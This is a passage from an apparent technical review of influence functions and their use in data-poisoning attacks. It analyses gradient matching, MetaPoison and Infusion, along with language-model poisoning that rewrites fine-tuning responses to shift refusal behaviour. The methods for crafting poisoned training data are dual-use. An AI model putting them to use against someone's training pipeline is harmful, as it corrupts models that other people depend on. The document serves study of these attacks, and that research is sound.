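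The kink in the hinge loss had spoiled the estimates for the support vector machine, so Koh and Liang used the smoothed loss $t\log(1+e^{(1-s)/t})$, where $s$ is the margin by which the classifier gets a sample right. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.95 with $t=0.001$ and still 0.91 with $t=0.1$.

Later work on deeper networks, reviewed in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates can disagree with retraining, and that the agreement depends on the network's depth, the regularisation and the chosen test point. Epifano and co-workers later attributed part of this fragility to how the tests were designed.

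Random variation in training is one such design problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the batches are random. Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting a sample changes it by 0.001. It would take about 5,000 runs with the sample and 5,000 without it just to reduce the standard error of the difference in average loss to the size of the effect. A low correlation in a test with one run per deletion may therefore be weak evidence that the estimate is wrong.

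### Damping, and the question it answers

Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature before inverting, replacing $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Like a ridge penalty, it shrinks the response mainly in flat directions. With $\lambda=0.01$, the response at a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 91. If $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature, damping also makes every curvature positive, so the matrix can be safely inverted.

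Damping is numerically convenient, and it also resembles stopping training early. In the earlier example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 gave a response of about 95 in a direction with curvature 0.001, close to the damped value of 91. In general, a damping constant of $1/(\eta T)$ roughly approximates $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. A damped estimate can therefore be more accurate than an undamped one for a network that stopped early. But the constant has to suit the training run, since an arbitrary one changes the predicted size of the effect.

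Damping also changes what the estimate approximates. If $G$ is a version of the Hessian without negative curvature, and the data change by adding a small vector $u$ to the average gradient, the damped estimate is the exact solution of

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top G\,\Delta\theta+\tfrac\lambda2\|\Delta\theta\|^2+u^\top\Delta\theta$$

When $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the first term measures how far the model's outputs on the training data move. The second measures how far the parameters move, and the third captures how the changed data pushes the parameters. For a perturbed sample, $u=\frac1nM\delta$. The estimate describes a model that responds to the changed data while staying close to its original outputs and parameters.

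Bae, Ng and colleagues reached this conclusion in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022). According to Hong and colleagues, the paper separated the errors due to starting from trained parameters, damping, incomplete training, linearisation and the numerical solver. Bae, Ng and colleagues argued that practical estimates often resemble a "proximal Bregman response function", which is the problem above with output change measured by the loss itself instead of the quadratic measure. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the point that the usual repairs to the Hessian move the estimate away from the effect of deleting a sample and retraining.

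This matters for poisoning because victims train in different ways. A model briefly fine-tuned on poisoned data will stay near its old parameters, as the estimate assumes, but one trained from scratch may end up far from the clean model's parameters.

### Replacing the Hessian

The matrix $G$ in most large-scale estimates is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The Hessian splits in the same way as the mixed derivative did:

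$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_iJ_{\theta,i}^\top(\nabla_f^2\ell_i)J_{\theta,i}}_{G}+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial f_k}\nabla_\theta^2f_k(x_i;\theta)$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but omits the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. If the model fits every training sample perfectly, the omitted term is zero and $G$ equals the Hessian $H$.

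A model whose only output is $\theta^2$ is fitted to a target of 1, with half the squared error as the loss. At the optimum, $\theta=1$, both $H$ and $G$ are 4. At $\theta=0.5$, before training has finished, $G$ is 1 but the true curvature $H$ is −0.5.

Even $G$ is too large for a big network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) ignores interactions between layers and, within each layer, treats the inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. For the layer in this example, it needs only two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients, and can invert each separately.

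K-FAC's independence assumption distorts the curvatures. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, measures the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions from the actual gradients, but it doesn't correct errors in the directions themselves.

Hong and colleagues measured how each of these simplifications affects the prediction. They used 1,797 images of digits, 8 by 8 pixels in size, and small fully connected networks so that they could compute the full Hessian and retrain about 5,000 times per setting. They trained the models on random halves of the data, with 50 random seeds. Better approximations to the Hessian generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored about the same as Gauss–Newton or higher. Gauss–Newton without interactions between layers came next, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

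The table breaks down the total loss of accuracy from the full Hessian to K-FAC by step, for an eight-layer network. "Matrix error" is the error in the inverse, and "LDS loss" is the drop in agreement with retraining.

| Simplification | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton instead of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
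| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within layers | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the switch to Gauss–Newton added little to the matrix error but caused most of the loss in LDS, so the size of an error in the matrix is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. By 1,000 epochs the switch had little effect, as expected once the model fits its data.

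It is unclear how far these results extend to large models. Hong and colleagues used no damping, discarded curvatures below $10^{-4}$ in size, and didn't test how much that cutoff mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction for GPT-2-type language models and left it out. They also scaled every gradient to length 1 to keep outliers from dominating. The highest-scoring samples were on average relevant to the behaviour being tested, but didn't always contain the specific fact or grammatical construction. These scores can help find influential samples, but after the rescaling they no longer predict an amount of loss.

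### When an exact derivative is useless

Differentiating through the whole training run avoids these approximations to the Hessian. But even an exact derivative can give a bad prediction if the loss doesn't vary smoothly with the data.

Suppose a perturbation of size $\delta$ raises the test loss by $\delta+0.01\sin(1000\delta)$. The sine term never adds more than 0.01, but it changes so fast that the slope at zero is 11. For $\delta=0.1$, the exact derivative predicts an increase of 1.1, while the true increase is 0.095. A cruder estimate that ignored the sine term would predict 0.1, which is close to the true value.

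Engstrom and colleagues use the term metasmoothness for how steadily a training routine responds to changes in its data. They measure it by training three times: on the original data, on data moved one step in some direction, and on data moved two steps. In their image experiments, the steps perturbed the pixels of 1,000 training images. They then check whether each parameter shifted the same way in both steps, giving more weight to parameters that moved further in the first. The score runs from −1 to 1.

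Suppose two parameters shift by 3 and −1 in the first step and by 2 and 1 in the second. The first parameter's shifts have the same sign, so its weight of 3/4 is added. The second's have opposite signs, so its weight of 1/4 is subtracted, and the score is 0.5. A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, because the test compares only signs. But it is one of the few retraining tests that perturb training inputs, and it requires only three training runs.

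Besides the network changes described earlier, Ilyas and Engstrom report a simpler remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the steps after that. The derivative then leaves out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

### Exact derivatives put to the test

Ilyas and Engstrom used only smooth training routines and fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the changed data could make retraining differ from the original run. Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to the weight of every training sample. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, this one derivative can be used to predict the effect of every possible deletion, just as one derivative with respect to the pixels can be used to predict the effect of every perturbation.

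In one test, random sets of 1% of the images were deleted from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs used to train an image classifier. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. In another test, the language model Gemma-2B was fine-tuned to follow instructions. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

MAGIC also predicted the actual values of the loss almost exactly. The predictions of EK-FAC and of TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, were of the wrong order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, because they are designed to predict the average over many training runs rather than the outcome of one.

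MAGIC became less accurate as more data was deleted, and its LDS fell noticeably when 20% was removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, which makes the linear prediction less accurate further from the original dataset. The method is also slow when an attack needs a separate derivative for each of many test points, since each derivative takes three to five times as long as a training run. An attacker who only wants to raise the mean loss needs just one derivative, that of the mean.

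A longer training run gave much worse results. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step back through training. Over all 30,518 steps, that rate would multiply the derivative by at least $10^{52}$, while ordinary 32-bit numbers only go up to about $3\times10^{38}$. About 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative's size on the way back made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

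The same method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues saved a model with 152 million parameters at four points in training and predicted the effect of deletions during the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. In the smaller model, it was 0.90–0.99 in short windows with large batches and fell to −0.08 in a window of 400 steps. The longer windows also used smaller batches, so the drop isn't due to length alone.

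These results suggest that a poisoner could predict the effect of changing data used near the end of training, or in a short fine-tuning run, much better than the effect of changing data used at the start. The poisoner would also need to know the victim's random seed. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the original.

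Some broader patterns did hold when the seed changed. Worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. An attacker who doesn't know the seed could therefore predict which kind of text the model is sensitive to, but not whether a particular block will help or harm it. Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging the predictions over several seeds to predict a new model. This works only if the runs have enough in common to show up in the average.

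### Groups of samples

An attacker usually alters many samples, so errors that are negligible for one can become serious. For least squares, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derive the exact effect of deleting a set $S$:

$$\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-S}=\big(X_{-S}^\top X_{-S}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}X_S^\top r_S$$

Here $X_S$ contains the inputs of the deleted samples, $r_S$ their residuals under the original model, $X_{-S}$ the remaining inputs, and $\lambda$ an optional ridge penalty. The first-order estimate uses the old curvature, $X^\top X+\lambda I$, as it does for single deletions. In the regression on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), deleting the last two raises the slope from 0.786 to 1, an increase of 0.214. The estimate gives 0.015, 14 times too small, because it still uses the old sum of squared inputs, 14, although the deletions reduce it to 1.

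Konrad and Kuschnig conclude that first-order estimates systematically understate the effects of sets and of highly influential samples, and that they are least accurate for the most influential sets, which are the ones a poisoner looks for. But deleting samples always removes curvature, while perturbing them can also add it, so the estimate for a perturbed group can be too low or too high.

Koh, Ang and co-workers studied group deletions in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). According to Hong and colleagues' summary, the influence estimates often ranked the groups well but could be far off in absolute terms. The ranking is enough for an attacker choosing which samples to alter, but not for someone who wants to know whether the resulting damage would be tolerable.

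### Influence after the inputs have changed

The linear prediction uses derivatives at the original data, so it becomes outdated if small perturbations change which samples matter and how. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) tested for such changes in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*. They perturbed the most influential 10% of training images (those whose deletion would raise the test loss most) within an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.03 and counted how many changed from helpful to harmful.

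They compared a plain two-layer network with one that first applied a simplified form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different parts of their input. In this network, attention mixes each image with the other training images according to their similarity. The table gives the share of influential images whose influence changed sign.

| Dataset | Plain network | With linearised attention |
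|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MNIST, two classes | 8.4% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 15.5% | 14.0% |

Minoza and colleagues attribute the difference to how this attention cubes the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions of variation in the data, so a ratio of 1,000 becomes a billion. The difference disappeared on the two-class CIFAR-10 data (cars and aeroplanes), which have a smaller ratio. Training against perturbed inputs also removed most of the difference, but it did so by raising the plain network's rate on MNIST to 43.4%.

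The test measures the effect of deleting an image before and after the perturbation, so a changed sign doesn't mean that the linear prediction of the damage was wrong. But a changed sign does strengthen the case for recomputing the derivatives after each small step, especially with attention. Minoza and colleagues also computed the influences with a formula instead of retraining. Attention between whole training images also differs considerably from attention between words in a language model.

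Their title makes a stronger claim. In the kernel regime, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters, so first-order estimates stay accurate throughout training. They calculate that attention would need a width above $10^{24}$ to reach this regime on MNIST. The proof they outline bounds the error from above, so it shows that such a width would be enough, but not that a smaller one would fail. In their own CIFAR-10 measurements at a width of 4,096, the attention network was closer to its infinite-width limit than the plain network was (a distance of 12.6 against 56.9), although it was moving away from the limit as the width grew. The sign changes are better evidence of a problem than the theorem.

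### Size, direction or neither

The linear prediction of an effect's size is reliable when the change to the data is small and training responds smoothly to it. Logistic regression with a single changed sample meets both conditions. So does a neural network if the attacker differentiates exactly through a smooth training run, knows its random seed and changes little of the data. For long runs, the evidence supports such predictions only over short stretches of training.

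When the Hessian is approximate, it is safer to use the prediction only to choose which samples to alter and in which direction to push them. The damping constant and the simplifications in EK-FAC both change the size of the predicted effect, and the correlations reported in most of the tests would not reveal either error. An attacker may need only the direction, so attacks built on these estimates can succeed even when the predicted damage is wrong.

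The linear prediction is unreliable in both size and direction when the derivative is taken through tens of thousands of steps of ordinary training, or when the attacker must guess the run's seed and the rankings change with the seed. The original derivatives also predict poorly when a perturbation is large enough to reverse the influence of many samples.

Outside small models, hardly anyone has compared the predicted damage from perturbed training inputs with the actual damage. The comparison takes two extra training runs, one with the full perturbation and one with the same perturbation scaled to half its size. If the half-sized perturbation does about half the damage, and both results match the prediction, the linear theory holds at the full perturbation's radius.

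## Experiments that raise the loss on chosen test points

Most attack experiments don't compare the linear prediction of the rise in test loss with the actual rise. Researchers perturb some training data, train a victim model on it, and report how often the model then misclassifies a chosen test image. The rise in loss is hard to infer from this success rate, because a prediction flips only when the loss passes a threshold. With two classes, the threshold is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A test image that the clean model classifies correctly with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.51 and flips after a rise of 0.18, while one at 99.9% confidence needs a rise of 0.69. Whether an attack succeeds is therefore not a reliable measure of the linear prediction's accuracy.

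### One photograph among 1,800

Koh and Liang believed theirs was the first attack to flip the predictions of an accurate neural network through invisible changes to training images. They took Inception v3, an image-recognition network already trained on a large photograph collection, and trained only its last layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. With unaltered training images, the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then tried to flip each of the 591 correct predictions separately, starting from the unaltered training set each time. Altering one training image flipped 335 of them (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

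The changes had to disappear when pixel values were rounded to 8 bits, so no value moved by more than about half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Saving an altered picture in an 8-bit format would therefore restore the original. The attack works only if the attacker can give the victim unrounded numbers, which rules out planting pictures on a website.

Such tiny changes could flip predictions partly because there were so many of them. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, about 268,000 numbers each, and under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the effects of changing all these numbers add up. The frozen layers also amplified the changes. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the mean distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by about the full mean distance in feature space (the numbers that the frozen layers pass to the last layer).

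The last layer is a logistic regression on those features, so the altered photograph is a substantially different input to it. The formula for small $\delta$ can easily fail over such a distance. The version for any $\delta$ is safer here, since one image has a weight of only 1/1,800, but it only gives the effect of a perturbation the attacker has already chosen. Koh and Liang dealt with this by retraining and recomputing the gradient after every small step. Their success is good evidence that the gradient points in a useful direction, but weak evidence about the predicted size of the effect, which they did not compare with the rise in loss.

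They also attacked many test points at once, using 30 photographs of the first author's dog in different poses and places. They altered one training image, the ambiguous picture of a dog and a fish, to raise the average loss over all 30 photographs, and this flipped 16 of the predictions.

### Matching the attacker's gradient

Freezing most of the network helped the attacker by fixing in advance which features the victim would use. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that the victim trains from scratch, starting from random parameters the attacker doesn't know. The attacker picks a test image, say an otter, and a wrong class, say Labrador retriever. Adding the otter to the training set with the label "Labrador" would easily succeed, because every training step on it would make that wrong answer more likely. The attacker can't control the labels, so instead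 perturbs real pictures of Labradors until their combined parameter gradient points in the same direction as the mislabelled otter's.

Write $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the loss on the otter with the label "Labrador", which the attacker wants to lower, and $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss on the poisoned data. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the attacker's loss by

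$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta\nabla R)-L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the victim lowers the attacker's loss simply by training as usual.

To craft the perturbations, Geiping and colleagues use a single model trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed. They maximise the cosine similarity between the otter image's gradient and the summed gradients of the perturbed images. They use the cosine because gradient lengths vary too much during training to match. They take 250 small steps, projecting the perturbations back into an $\ell_\infty$ ball after each one, and keep the best result from eight random starting points.

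The method of Geiping and colleagues is closely related to the linear prediction for one gradient step. The derivative of the inner product of the training gradient and the adversarial gradient with respect to a training image is $M^\top\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$, with no inverse Hessian. Geiping and colleagues recompute the gradients as the images change, so they don't need the parameter gradient to respond linearly to $\delta$. They do assume that directions found at one set of parameters remain useful at all the others the victim model passes through during training.

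Their proposition states when gradient matching must work. It assumes that the victim uses plain gradient descent, that $L_{\text{adv}}$ has a lower bound, and that its gradient changes by at most $C$ times the distance the parameters move. If, for some constant $\beta<1$, every learning rate satisfies

$$\eta_k C<\beta\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla R(\theta_k)\|}$$

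then the attacker's loss falls at every step. (The proposition as printed has the ratio upside down, but the proof has it the right way up.) The condition keeps the victim from stepping so far that the attacker's loss starts to rise again.

The proposition also claims, incorrectly, that the gradient of the attacker's loss tends to zero if the cosine stays above some positive number. Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, and training starts at $\theta=1$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step halves $\theta$, and both gradients stay positive, so the cosine is always 1. The attacker's loss falls from 2 towards 0.5, where its gradient is 1, because training converges to the minimum of the training loss. The proof treats the upper limit on the learning rate as if it were the rate the victim used. Aligned gradients therefore guarantee that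 the attacker's loss falls at each step, but not that the prediction ever flips.

The alignment assumption is hard to satisfy, because the attacker enforces alignment at only one set of parameters and only for the perturbed images, while about 99% of the training data is clean. Geiping and colleagues checked it by measuring the average cosine while training a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. In the clean run, the cosine became negative after the first phase, so ordinary training worked against the attack. In the poisoned run, it stayed positive until training ended.

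### Budgets and success rates

Geiping and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the victim chose the attacker's class, which is harder than causing just any error. The radii below are on a scale from 0 to 255. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Victim | Share of images perturbed | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
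| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 32 | 86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, benchmark of 100 cases | 1% | 8 | 45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

The ImageNet attack did better than the CIFAR-10 benchmark at the same radius, while poisoning a much smaller share of the data. Image size may be part of the reason. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10, so the same $\ell_\infty$ ball allows perturbations seven times as long in the $\ell_2$ norm. But the ImageNet figure comes from only ten targets with one victim model each, and eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

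Victims usually crop and flip their training images at random, which can weaken a carefully aligned perturbation. When Geiping and colleagues crafted perturbations for CIFAR-10 without accounting for this, their attack succeeded 100% of the time against victims that did not crop or flip the images, but 32.5% of the time against victims that did. Applying random crops and flips while crafting the perturbations raised the success rate against victims that cropped and flipped to 91%.

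Success also depended on the victim's architecture. In the benchmark, perturbations made with a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of cases against that architecture, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Using two surrogates of each type raised the rate for VGG11 to 35% and hardly changed the others. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its architecture and training routine. At a radius of 32, the wrong class ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. They tried only one target there, so the result shows little more than that an attack on an unknown system is possible.

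### Differentiating through a few training steps

A few months earlier, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, had come closer to solving the two-level problem itself. They let a surrogate model take two training steps on the poisoned data, compute the attacker's loss after the second, and differentiate back through both steps to the pixels. For a sample used in both steps, the recursion for a training run gives the corresponding parameter shift as

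$$\Delta\theta_2\approx-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big[(I-\eta H_1)M_0+M_1\Big]\delta$$

Gradient matching leaves out the interaction between the two steps, which enters through $I-\eta H_1$.

Two steps are very few compared with the roughly 100,000 in a full training run in their setting. Huang and colleagues defend the choice partly by citing a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the derivative short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Their other reason, which matters more for an attacker who can't see the victim's run, is that perturbations fitted to one surrogate overfit. They work on that network at that point in training but fail on a network with a new random start. Huang and colleagues therefore average the attacker's loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each update to the images, they train every surrogate for another epoch, and they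 restart a surrogate from new random parameters when it finishes training.

The exact derivative through one complete training run predicts well only when the attacker knows the seed. Otherwise, this average over many possible victims is probably a better guide.

Huang and colleagues perturbed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 images) and succeeded in 40–90% of attacks, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. They kept the perturbations within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 but also allowed a small colour shift, so the total change could exceed that radius. The success rate fell most between 1% and 0.1% of images perturbed, though altering a single dog image occasionally made a ResNet20 misclassify the chosen test image. An older method, which perturbs training images until a fixed network gives them the same features as the test image, never succeeded against networks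 trained from scratch.

Fine-tuning was much easier to attack than training from scratch. When the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker knew, altering about 25 of 50,000 images gave the attack a 100% success rate, without any colour shift. Attacks on training from scratch used about twenty times as many altered images and had success rates of 40–90%.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to make victims assign a test image to any class except its own. This is close to raising the loss on that image, as in the two-level problem. They perturbed training images from the target's class and succeeded against 100% of victims when the target was a bird and 95% when it was an aeroplane. However, the budget was 10% of CIFAR-10, which is every training image in the target's class.

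Gradient matching requires far less computation than MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues equate MetaPoison's computation to nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, and estimate that poisoning ImageNet on one graphics processor would take more than 500 days with MetaPoison and under four hours with gradient matching, their own method. They also found gradient matching more successful, with a success rate of 90% against 42.5% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The size of that gap is less certain, because they ran MetaPoison at a radius of 16, while its settings had been tuned for a radius of 8 plus a colour change.

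### Infusion and the late checkpoint

Infusion, the method of Rosser and colleagues, again uses the formula at the optimum, but with EK-FAC in place of the exact inverse Hessian. They trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For each attack, they selected the 100 training images with the most negative influence and perturbed them to raise the probability of a chosen class for a chosen test image. They then trained the checkpoint from epoch nine for one more epoch on the poisoned data.

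The experiment paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, making 2,000 trials. The attack raised the probability of the chosen class in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average, and increased the share of trials in which that class ranked first from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because in 200 trials the chosen class was the one the model already predicted. In the other 1,800, the attack put the chosen class first 547 times, or 30%.

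The chosen class became more likely in every trial, but the prediction flipped in fewer than a third because a flip also depends on the class's starting probability. The log-odds of the class rose by 5.14 on average, which multiplies its odds by about 170. A class that starts at a probability of 1% then reaches 63%, while one that starts at 0.01% reaches only 1.7%. A linear theory could be equally accurate in both cases, but only the first would count as a success.

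Rosser and colleagues state a norm-ball radius of 1.0, but it probably never limited the perturbations. They took 50 steps with a step size of 0.001. If each step changes every pixel value by at most 0.001, as in the usual signed version of this search, the total change is at most 0.05, a twentieth of the stated radius. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is about 13 of 255 intensity levels, while a radius of 1.0 would allow any image to become any other. The paper gives neither the exact update rule nor the pixel scale, and if the steps were raw gradients, the distance would depend on their length. It is therefore safer to calculate the loss amplification from the measured size of the perturbations, because dividing by the stated radius could make it 20 times too small.

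Rosser and colleagues compared Infusion with three simpler changes to the data, using 50 trials for each:

- Random noise of the same $\ell_\infty$ size had almost no effect, as the theory predicts. This also rules out the extra epoch of training as the cause.
- Replacing the most influential training image with one copy of the test image, labelled with the chosen class, did much less than Infusion.
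- Replacing all 100 images with such copies generally did more, although Infusion came close in some trials.

Perturbing the most negatively influential images gave clearly stronger attacks than perturbing random images, the most positively influential ones, or the last 100 in the training order. Rosser and colleagues did not try ranking images by the dual norm of $g_i$, the more direct measure.

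The effect weakened as they moved the starting point back from the ninth epoch towards retraining from scratch. They suggest this is because the model has more time to recover and higher-order errors build up. This agrees with the retraining tests, where predictions were accurate over short stretches of training but failed over long ones.

Gradient matching and MetaPoison survive training from scratch, so the effect of small perturbations does not always fade. The difference may arise because both methods usually perturb a larger share of CIFAR-10 than Infusion does. Infusion also fits its perturbations to one trained network, and with so little damping it may rely heavily on flat directions peculiar to that network. No direct comparison distinguishes between these explanations.

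Infusion transferred only weakly between architectures. Rosser and colleagues made perturbations with the residual network and with a plain convolutional network, and tested each set on both networks in 300 trials. Perturbations generally transferred better from the plain network to the residual one than in the other direction. The probability of the chosen class often rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but these are the best results for each pair of classes, so the typical effect was probably smaller.

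### Ciphers and short stories

Small perturbations are hard to define for text, but a language model turns each token (a word, part of a word or a single character) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be changed gradually. In their first text experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained a small language model on 30,000 Caesar ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They then tried to make it encrypt with the wrong shift by directly perturbing the embeddings of 100 training examples during retraining. They acknowledge that an attacker who supplies only text could not do this.

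The radius here was 20, with 30 steps of size 0.1. Signed steps would cover a distance of at most 3, so again the radius would not limit the perturbation. Neither number is meaningful to a human reader, because a distance between embeddings does not translate into a visible difference between letters.

The attack moved the model in the intended direction without changing its answers. In one example, the log-probability of the wrong shift rose by 2.24 relative to that of the correct shift, but the model remained confident in the correct one. Rosser and colleagues ran 1,517 trials with alphabets of 26 and 29 letters. With 26 letters, shifts that share a factor with 26 were easier to attack than the others. No shifts share a factor with 29, which is prime, and success was lower overall with that alphabet. The researchers connect this to the circular patterns that such models often use to represent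 modular arithmetic, and conclude that the attack mainly strengthens tendencies already present in the model.

Their second text experiment used a model with about 8 million parameters, trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. They wanted to make the model favour one animal word where it would normally use another. This time they produced real text. The search treated each position in a story as a mixture of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, gradually adjusted the mixtures, then kept the most heavily weighted token at each position. This changed about 19 tokens per story, or 10% of the text.

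Rounding breaks the link with the linear theory. At each position, it either restores the original token or substitutes a different one, so the final text can lie far from the point that the search found. A limit on the number of changed tokens is easier to interpret, but it treats a swapped comma and a swapped noun as equally large changes. In one attack meant to replace "bee" with "cat" in the model's output, the search deleted "cat" from a training story and inserted "bee" and "hive". A reader would notice the change but might not recognize its purpose.

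Rosser and colleagues changed 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps and repeated only those steps. The chosen animal's probability usually rose, and by more than that of other animals. The chosen animal became more likely than the original word at only about 0.1% of positions.

Much larger effects are possible if the attacker may rewrite text freely. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of training examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of deleting examples or changing their weight, but deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that were sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in these examples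 with refusals reliably made the models decline more often, and replacing the responses with direct answers made the models decline less often. Both changes had larger effects than rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way.

Luo and colleagues kept each instruction (the input) and replaced its response (the label), with no limit on the size of the change. Their result therefore does not test small input perturbations. It does suggest that influence scores can help an attacker choose where to intervene in a language model, even when the scores fail to predict the effect of a change in weight.

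### What the designs can support

The success rates of these attacks are not directly comparable, because the victims start from different places and the attackers know different things.

| Attack | Images changed | Victim's starting point | Model used to craft the attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | 1 to 10 of 1,800 | Pretrained network, only the last layer trained | The victim's own | 57% to nearly 100% |
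| Huang and colleagues | 500 of 50,000 | Random | 24 surrogates | 40–90% |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.05% of over a million | Random | One public pretrained model | 80% |
| Rosser and colleagues | 100 of 45,000 | The attacker's checkpoint after nine of ten epochs | The victim's own | 30% of new predictions |

Koh and Liang's experiment comes closest to meeting the assumptions of the linear theory, because the last layer has a single best solution and the attacker knows the victim model exactly and changes very little of the data. The experiment supports the claim that the gradient finds harmful perturbations in that setting. However, there are only two classes, so any error on a test image produces the attacker's preferred answer. The result also doesn't extend to a network that learns new features from the poisoned images.

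Infusion tests the same formula on a full network, but only over one epoch from a known state. This setup is a fair model of an attacker who poisons the data for a short fine-tuning run on a public checkpoint. The result is poor evidence about attacks on data used early in a long training run, and Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that their attack would survive full pretraining.

Attacks on networks trained from scratch are the best evidence of a practical threat, because the attacker knows neither the random initialization nor the order of the data. However, the attackers usually knew the architecture and had the rest of the training data, and they succeeded less often when they had to guess the architecture. These attacks are also the weakest evidence for the linear prediction, because they use derivatives only to find a direction and measure the size of the effect by experiment.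 Geiping and colleagues never estimate how far the test loss will move, and Huang and colleagues look only two training steps ahead.

### Averages over very different targets

All these averages also depend on which test points the researchers chose. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. They ran a separate attack for each picture and each of the nine other classes, 900 in all. Each attack perturbed 1% of the training data and was tested on eight victim models. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to it: 59% fooled all eight victims, and 17% fooled fewer than 40% of them. The average from a test with ten targets can therefore be much higher or lower by chance, which is why Geiping and colleagues' figure of 32.5%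 has a standard error of 12 points.

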